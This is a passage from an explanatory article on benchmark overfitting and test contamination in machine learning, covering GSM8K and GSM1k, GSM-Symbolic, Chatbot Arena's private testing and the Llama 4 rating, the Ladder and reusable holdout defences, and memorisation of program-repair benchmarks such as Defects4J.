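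A small simulation by the blogger levon003 shows both effects. The blogger trained models with 24 different settings on an invented task, chose the one that scored best on 100 test items, and measured its accuracy on 10,000 fresh ones. Over 600 repetitions, the winner's test score was on average 1.5 points higher than its accuracy on the fresh items. If all 24 models had been about 91 per cent accurate and their errors had been independent, the gap would have been more than 5 points. But the models were variants of one method trained on the same data, so they probably made many of the same errors, and some may also have been truly better than others.

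Recht and colleagues propose two further explanations. One is that developers can only submit models that normal training produces, which excludes unusual models that would fit the test items by accident. The other is that researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, an algorithm that protects a leaderboard by limiting what contestants learn from it. The evidence from image benchmarks and Kaggle is not enough to choose between these explanations.

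### A second set of school maths problems

Organisers kept the test items out of the training sets for the image and Kaggle models, but language models learn from web text that may include the test. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was one of the most influential benchmarks for language models between 2022 and 2024. In one problem, a man writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year.

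Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, for about $180,000. The team worked at Scale AI, which produces training data. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of similar length and had to write an original one that took a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Other workers checked the problems, and another group solved them without seeing the answers. If the second answer differed from the first, the team threw the problem out. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks. The team discarded 170 more so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

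They also tested whether the two sets were equally hard. Workers asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems each, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new set is probably no harder and perhaps slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K appeared also did about equally well on both sets. That check is weak for one of them, a version of GPT-2, because it solved less than 1 per cent of either set.

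In the paper's final version, the largest drop is 8 percentage points. The Phi models from Microsoft and the Mistral models from the French company of that name did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama followed the same pattern less strongly. This selection gives the drop in points under the usual prompt and under one with different worked examples and answer wording:

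| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
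| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The standard error of most of these drops is between 1 and 2 points, so the small ones could be chance. The last column is another reason to trust a pattern across a family of models more than a single model's result. In one extreme case, the other prompt raised a DeepSeek maths model's GSM8K score from 19 to 76 per cent and turned its 3-point advantage on the new problems into a 6-point drop. The scoring program marks an answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format, and this can affect a score much more than memorisation does.

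Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got half of GSM1k right, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

### How much of the drop was memory?

A model that has seen a text in training tends to assign it a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems, using the average

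(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | the text before *x*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of text, *p* is the probability that the model gives it, and *c* is the number of characters. Models that gave the problems higher probabilities also tended to have larger drops on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the test but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

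Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the GSM8K problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores the individual steps of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about the right reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma maths models, by contrast, had hardly any drop, although they assigned the test a high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A gap could also arise without leaked problems if developers collected training problems that resembled GSM8K, or if they overfitted as Kaggle entrants can, by keeping whichever version of a model scored best on the test.

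The leading models' scores barely dropped, perhaps because their developers had been more careful to remove test problems from the training data, or because the models were good enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone. A strong model also has little to gain from memorising the old problems. GPT-4o solved 93 per cent of the new ones, so even perfect recall of the old ones could have opened a gap of only 7 points.

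Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k secret but promised to publish it by June 2025. They expected school maths to be too easy by then to distinguish new models. In mid-2024, top models already had reported scores above 95 per cent on GSM8K.

### Changing the names and numbers

Writing new problems by hand is expensive. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The letter-writing problem could become one about a woman who writes a four-page letter to three friends. They tested 25 models, reported that accuracy consistently fell on the new versions, and concluded that the models were not really reasoning. The paper attracted wide attention, and critics soon questioned its statistics, including in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published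 in ICLR Blogposts.

The 5,000 new problems are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, because the 50 versions of a hard problem are all likely to be hard. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for this. They fitted the equation

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *variant* + *u*,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *variant* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and *u* is a separate adjustment for each of the 100 templates. If *b* is reliably below 0, the changes themselves make the model worse. It differed significantly from 0 for only eight of the 20 models.

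The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a problem. A problem with the numbers 3 and 2 scores 0.8, and one with 30 and 20 scores 2.8. When they took number size into account, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining cases. For those models, weakness at arithmetic may explain the drop just as well as memory of the original wording.

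These results undermine the general claim about reasoning, but they don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added irrelevant remarks to some problems, which caused much larger drops. But some of these remarks could be read as relevant. If a shopper buys 12 apples and three are bruised, a reader might reasonably wonder whether to count the bruised ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the original effect with such ambiguous problems included, but found a far smaller effect without them.

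### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a type of question without showing it any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to the training text and choosing the mix of training text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers consider the practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

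They studied 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through the further training that turns them into assistants. For GSM8K and for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, they fitted the equation

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is the score, *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage for the same computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

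They then trained every model on the same practice questions before the test. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones much less, and θ became too small to distinguish from zero. When only some of the older models received this training, they gained an advantage similar to that of the newer ones.

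Leaked questions could in principle explain the original advantage too. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers normally score these by checking which of four answers the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. If they had memorised the questions, they should have led in both formats. The newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice tests, with no clear advantage in knowledge.

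Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 models, and the older Pythia models seemed to do no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored about as well as expected from the amount of computation used to train them. On ImageNet, by contrast, rankings were the most dependable result. The ImageNet models had all learned from the same training pictures, so none had an advantage in preparation.

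The score gains from this kind of training are not benchmark overfitting in Böhme's sense. Practising multiple-choice questions also improves performance on a new multiple-choice test, so a rebuilt test would not reveal these gains. A user who wants maths problems solved benefits from a model that has practised them, even if an older model could have caught up with the same practice. Giving models equal practice instead measures how good a starting point each one is for further training. It also requires enough suitable practice material, which does not exist for every task.

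### Leaked answers in newer models

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the developers of most language models don't publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith and advises benchmark makers to hold some items back.

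*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported unusually direct evidence of test leakage. Researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue writing after their answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the test, with the correct answers. Over many runs, it reproduced 80 per cent of the GSM8K test problems in full. The other three models reproduced between 1 and 5 per cent.

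The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every reproduced problem as wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17 per cent. Across 20 benchmarks its average fell from 85 to 69, which took it from first place among the four models to last.

The model's score fell to 17 per cent, but the highest score the rule allowed was 20 per cent, because the model had reproduced the rest of the test. It solved about 86 per cent of the problems it had not reproduced, compared with 92 per cent of those it had. This difference of 6 points is close to the larger drops on GSM1k. It may understate the effect of the leak, because the model could also have trained on the remaining problems without reproducing them. Fresh problems would give a better estimate.

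The same researchers also reran MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 existing programming tasks and updates the tests to match. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84 per cent of the original tasks and 68 per cent of the changed ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 76 to 63 per cent. The researchers interpret these drops as signs of tuning to the original tasks. For GSM1k, Zhang and Da's team had people solve both sets of problems. This comparison had no such check, so some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

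A controlled experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a clearer measure of how much leaked answers can raise scores. Researchers trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks, for a total of fewer than 14,000. The first copy averaged 42.5 per cent on the six benchmarks and the second 53.3 per cent. On two of the six, the second copy also beat a third trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

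That gain of nearly 11 points is about ten times the typical gap among the top submissions in Kaggle's largest contests, where teams had checked their scores thousands of times. The two figures come from different tasks and kinds of model, and Llemma's results show that a few leaked problems may have no effect. But a large difference is plausible, because each Kaggle submission returns only one score for thousands of hidden items, whereas training on a leaked test gives a model the answer to every question.

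## Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many private submissions

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks language models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. It has no answer key, whereas training on a leaked test works because the test's questions and answers are fixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models to reply side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

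### From votes to ratings

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors from pairwise results. If two models have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the time. Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one.

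The best models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model won only 58 per cent of its votes against the 20th. This corresponds to a gap of about 56 rating points, an average of 3 per place, so a small error in a rating can move a model several places.

### Testing in private

Developers can also enter unreleased models under invented names. Arena collects votes on each one, tells the developer the result and removes the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this lets a company test many variants and publish only the highest-rated one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

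"The Leaderboard Illusion" studied records of 2 million votes on 243 models. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and 16 more from Meta on the image leaderboard. It found none from academic laboratories.

To see what a company could gain by choosing the best of several private submissions, the researchers privately entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

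Each rating is uncertain by 20 to 30 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the gap between the identical copies is slightly more than one standard error, which is ordinary luck. The gap between the two different versions is a little over two standard errors and probably reflects some real difference.

### How much of the best rating is luck?

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants, and each rating has an independent standard error of 5 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-rated variant will therefore seem about 10 points better than it is, enough to raise it roughly three places near the top.

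The standard error of a model's score is roughly 350/√*n* points after *n* votes, if its opponents are well measured and of similar strength. Reaching a standard error of 5 points takes nearly 5,000 votes. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong variants would score about 22 points above its true strength.

Two things can change this result. If the variants' errors have a correlation ρ, part of each error is common to all of them, and picking the highest rating doesn't select for that part. The inflation is then 10 × √(1 − ρ) points. If the variants really differ in quality, the company also selects for quality, so luck explains less of the winner's lead:

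| 27 variants, standard error of 5 points | Winner's lead over the average variant | Part due to luck | Part due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Equally good, errors correlated at 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Equally good, errors correlated at 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| True ratings vary with a standard deviation of 5 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| True ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 | 22 | 4 | 18 |

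Correlation between variants matters most on fixed tests, where they all answer the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The correlation is hard for outsiders to estimate. In one family of models they trained, it was 0.90 across all the questions pooled but only 0.46 for the combined score, because a small maths test contributed most of the noise. On Arena, each variant gets its own prompts and voters, so the errors are probably close to independent.

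A company can also benefit from luck without any private testing. Hays and colleagues proved that publicly entering several copies of a model can raise a developer's chance of ranking first, since each copy is another chance at a lucky rating. To prevent this, they propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their ratings, so a lucky copy gains nothing. But the proposal assumes that every entry is public, so it would not stop a company from discarding weak variants after a private test.

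### Training on Arena's prompts

Private tests also give developers data, because their models receive the prompts that visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 per cent. Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka.

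Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with different shares of Arena data, keeping the amount of training the same. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o choosing between each model's answer and that of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU:

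| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena, but it is closer to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. It does not fit Böhme's definition of overfitting, because MMLU is a different kind of test and a gain on ArenaHard would probably carry over to new prompts from the same visitors. The model gets better at what Arena's visitors ask for, which may be less useful to people who want something else.

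### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users who tried the public version noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version.

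The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The operators also tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

The operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. But Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

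*The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name Meta in its conference abstract, but says that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that ranked second. The other variants' ratings are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much luck contributed. The consistent difference in style suggests that customisation mattered more than luck. Voters may have preferred the experimental model, in which case more votes would have confirmed its rating. The rating was misleading because it belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

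### The operators' reply

In its response to Singh and colleagues, Arena disputed most of their main claims.

The largest disagreement was about how much private testing can raise a rating. Singh and colleagues' paper gives the boost in their simulation as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the result depended entirely on how widely the researchers had let the variants' scores vary. They also objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and they saw nothing wrong with helping a company find its best model. Their own simulation, which used Arena data, gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

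The operators' figure of 11 points is plausible. The best score among 50 equally good variants is on average 2.2 standard errors too high, so a boost of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. Luck alone would produce a 50-point boost with 20 variants only if the standard error were about 27 points, which corresponds to fewer than 200 votes per variant. Most of the boost in the researchers' simulation must therefore come from real differences between the variants.

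The operators replied that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the test gives no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues needed only to show that luck can separate two identical models by several places in the ranking. A company that picks the higher rating benefits from that luck.

The operators denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could test as many variants as their capacity allowed, and that they had published this policy in March 2024. Since January 2025 they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Even so, a uniform rule benefits a company with many variants to test more than it benefits a university with one.

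They also objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8 per cent of the platform, and put the figure at 40.9 per cent. The difference is mostly in how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 per cent of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent to models with only their weights open, a total of 38.6 per cent.

The operators pointed out that the training experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's Arena rating would rise as much. But ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with Arena's, so some rise is likely. The operators confirmed that they showed the best models more often and said this made the site better for visitors.

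### What changed by late 2026

The operators had promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025. Any model that a developer first tests anonymously and then releases gets a "preliminary" rating until it has enough fresh votes, but the rule no longer specifies how many.

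Votes cast after a model's release are free of the selection effect, but if the earlier votes still count, the inflation in the rating shrinks only gradually. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and 3,000 from after, about half of the original inflation remains. Arena does not state in its published rules whether it discards the earlier votes.

The changelog lists other fixes. In July 2025 the operators strengthened their filter for very common prompts, which removes about 10 per cent of votes, and improved their method for giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. In September they began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

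As of late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard rating before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

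Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, which the operators adopted only in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every rating, including those of private variants | No. Developers get private results and can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Developers can test several, as far as capacity allows |
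| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose models for votes so as to reduce uncertainty | In part. Chances are "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes |

The sampling rule had changed recently. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of such adjustments.

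### A thousand random answer sheets

On Arena, a company that picks the best of many equal variants gains a few points of luck. On a fixed test, a developer who combines what many submissions reveal can gain far more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on contests where participants submit answers to hidden test items and see their scores. A slightly stronger version works like this on a test with 10,000 yes-or-no items:

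1. Fill in 1,000 answer sheets at random, submit them all and note the scores.
2. If a sheet scores below 50 per cent, swap every yes and no on it.
3. For each item, give the answer that most of the 1,000 sheets now give.

A random sheet scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of half a point. After the swaps, every sheet scores at least 50 per cent, and the average is 50.4. About 504 of the 1,000 sheets should therefore be right on any one item. The standard deviation of that number is about 16, so 504 is a quarter of a standard deviation above a tie, and the majority is right on about 60 per cent of the items. On fresh items the majority is right only half the time, because the scores contained no information about those items.

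The best single sheet would score only about 51.6 per cent, so most of the gain comes from combining the sheets. In general, combining *k* submissions to a test of *n* items raises the score to about Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the bell-curve function from the ImageNet calculation. With 100,000 submissions to the same test, an entrant with no ability would score more than 99 per cent.

Blum and Hardt calculate that rounding the scores helps only if it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, or one percentage point for this test. Kaggle reported scores to five decimal places. It also limits how often participants can submit. The attack doesn't work on Arena because Arena has no fixed list of correct answers to recover.

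### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a participant a new score only when it is clearly better than the old one. The organisers choose a step, such as one percentage point, and apply these rules to each submission:

1. Compute its score on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the participant's displayed best by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and display it.
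3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

In the attack above, the first random sheet might get a displayed score of 50 per cent. A later sheet must then score more than 51 per cent, and about one in 44 does so by luck. The next threshold is 52 per cent, which only about one random sheet in 30,000 exceeds. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing from most of the 1,000 submissions.

The proof uses the same idea. With a step of one point, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are. That limits how much information about the hidden answers can get out. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the displayed best is very likely to be within a constant times

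(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the participant's best submission. With ordinary scoring, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the two expressions are 0.12 and 0.32, leaving out the constants. For a million submissions, the first rises only to 0.13, while the second exceeds the whole range of possible scores. A guaranteed error of around 12 points is still too loose to separate close competitors, though the actual error may be much smaller.

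Because organisers may not know which step to choose, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the order of the top ten hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound. The evidence that it resists attack comes from the proof and a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers.

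The Ladder hides real improvements that are smaller than the step, and it doesn't report the accuracy of submissions that score below the best. A participant with several accounts can also collect feedback from each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

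The reusable holdout is meant for developers who want to check many ideas against hidden data, even when none of them sets a record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call their main version Thresholdout. The developer has a training set and asks about a model's accuracy. The algorithm holds a hidden set from the same source and does the following:

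1. Compute the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two are close, allowing for some random noise, return the training accuracy.
3. If they are far apart, return the hidden accuracy plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the algorithm treats two scores as close if they differ by up to about 2 points. If a model gets 92 per cent of the training items right and 91 per cent of the hidden ones, the developer sees 92 and learns only that the two scores are close. If the model instead gets 85 per cent of the hidden items right, the developer might see 85.4, which is the hidden score with noise added. The noise hides the effect of any single item, so the developer cannot gradually work out the hidden answers.

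If the hidden set has *n* items, the total number of safe queries can grow exponentially with *n*, but the number of times that training accuracy is misleading can grow only with about *n*². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this second limit. A developer who keeps overfitting to the training set will therefore reach it.

Both sets must also be random samples from the same source. That was realistic for the image benchmarks, but a large language model's test questions are not a random sample of its training text. If the hidden questions are already in the training text, adding noise to the scores does not help.

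### Why leaderboards do without them

No major leaderboard appears to use either algorithm. In 2015 Blum and Hardt still hoped to see the Ladder tried in a real contest. Arena's published rules include neither algorithm, and neither would fit a site where every visitor brings a new prompt.

Kaggle relies on its private leaderboards instead, and the gaps there have usually been small. Blum and Hardt point out that a participant who ignores scores unless they are well above the previous best is already following the Ladder's rule.

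Kaggle's staff now worry more about leaked data. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that organisers should treat test data as leaked once they have put it online or sent it to a model over a network. They recommend a steady supply of new tasks, even though this makes results harder to reproduce.

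## Defects4J and SWE-bench Verified: known bugs and leaked fixes

Leaked answers are especially hard to avoid in program repair, where a tool or model has to fix a bug in a program. Benchmark makers take most of their bugs from open-source projects, whose maintainers have already published the fixes. Anyone who trains a language model on public code may therefore train it on the answers. Software engineers and machine-learning researchers both use such benchmarks. Two of the best known are Defects4J, a set of Java bugs released in 2014, and SWE-bench, a set of Python tasks from 2023.

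### Eleven repair tools on five sets of bugs

Each bug in Defects4J comes with the faulty program and the project's own tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. A repair tool edits the program until every test passes. The early tools did this without language models. For example, jMutRepair changes operators in suspicious conditions, and jGenProg inserts, removes and replaces statements, using code from elsewhere in the same program.

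By 2019 researchers had published at least 24 such tools for Java and had tested 22 of them on Defects4J. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, asked whether the tools did as well on other bugs. They ran 11 tools on Defects4J and four other sets, allowing two hours for each attempt. The 23,551 attempts took 314 days of computing time. The last column of this table is calculated from their counts of patches and errors:

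| Benchmark | Bugs | Bugs patched by at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error | Successes among the other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47% | 21% | 16% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 15% | 65% | 7% |
| Bears | 251 | 10% | 53% | 6% |

Durieux and colleagues concluded that all 11 tools overfit Defects4J. They count a tool as overfitting a benchmark if it does significantly better there than on others, which is a looser definition than Böhme's. Bugs.jar comes closest to a second benchmark built like Defects4J, because its makers collected bugs the same way from eight other projects. But its programs are larger, and the study measured each tool once instead of tracking its gains over time.

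The conclusion about all 11 tools also depends on pooling the other four sets, and two-thirds of the pooled bugs come from Bugs.jar. The tool Cardumen patched a larger share of the bugs in Bears (5 per cent) and QuixBugs (10 per cent) than in Defects4J (4 per cent).

Durieux and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The tools' developers may have debugged their software on Defects4J, so that it runs smoothly there but crashes elsewhere. Defects4J may contain more bugs of the types that the tools can repair. Or the way its makers cleaned up the bugs may have made them easier to repair. Programmers often mix a fix with unrelated changes, so the makers rebuilt each faulty version to differ from the corrected one only by the fix. In at least one case this left part of the solution in the faulty program, which already contains `isNegativeZero`, a helper function that the programmer wrote when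 fixing the bug.

They think the debugging explanation is the most plausible, and the error counts support it. On Bugs.jar, for example, 200 attempts failed because the command that started the tool was too long for the operating system. A developer who hit that problem on Defects4J would have fixed it. But errors explain only part of the difference. The tools succeeded about five times as often on Defects4J as on Bugs.jar, and still more than twice as often when attempts that ended in an error are left out. The tools also did worse on the small programs of QuixBugs and IntroClassJava, where errors were rare, than on Defects4J.

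These figures count patches that pass all the tests, and such patches are often wrong. For instance, a tool can delete the code that triggers a test failure instead of fixing it. In an earlier experiment with three tools on Defects4J, researchers judged the patches by hand and found a correct one for only 9 of the 47 bugs that the tools had patched.

### Did language models memorise Defects4J?

Language models later replaced most of these techniques, and researchers began to suspect that the models had memorized the fixes. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) found 80 per cent of Defects4J's projects in The Stack, a public collection of code on which many developers train models. They gave models part of a corrected file and checked how often each model predicted the next five tokens (short pieces of text) exactly. An older model,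 codegen-multi, did so 82 per cent of the time on Defects4J and 48 per cent of the time on Java code from 2024. For one bug, it reproduced the rest of the published fix word for word, including the comments.

Newer models showed weaker signs of memorisation. The smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models tested scored 44 per cent on Defects4J and 38 per cent on the code from 2024. It is hard to tell from these figures whether a model has memorised a fix or only the program, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model that had seen only the faulty file would also predict most of the corrected one.

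A more direct test is to rewrite the faulty code without changing what it does and see whether the model can still repair it. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, replaced names with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and nested some conditions inside others. They asked seven models to repair each version ten times. As a comparison, they gave three of the models bugs from GitBug-Java, a set that its makers collected from fixes made in 2023 so that fewer models would have seen them. A selection of the results:

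| Model and benchmark | Bugs included | Success on original | Success on rewritten | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Defects4J | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Defects4J | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |
| StarCoder2 7B, Defects4J | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | −0.3 |
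| GPT-4o, GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GitBug-Java | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | 8.7 |

All seven models did worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs, but part of the drop comes from how De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs. They included a bug only if the model had repaired its original version at least once in ten attempts, which favours bugs the model repaired by luck. If a model's true success rate on a group of bugs is 5 per cent, it will repair about 40 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts, and its average success rate on those will be about 12.5 per cent. In ten new attempts at the same original bugs, its average would fall back to about 5 per cent.

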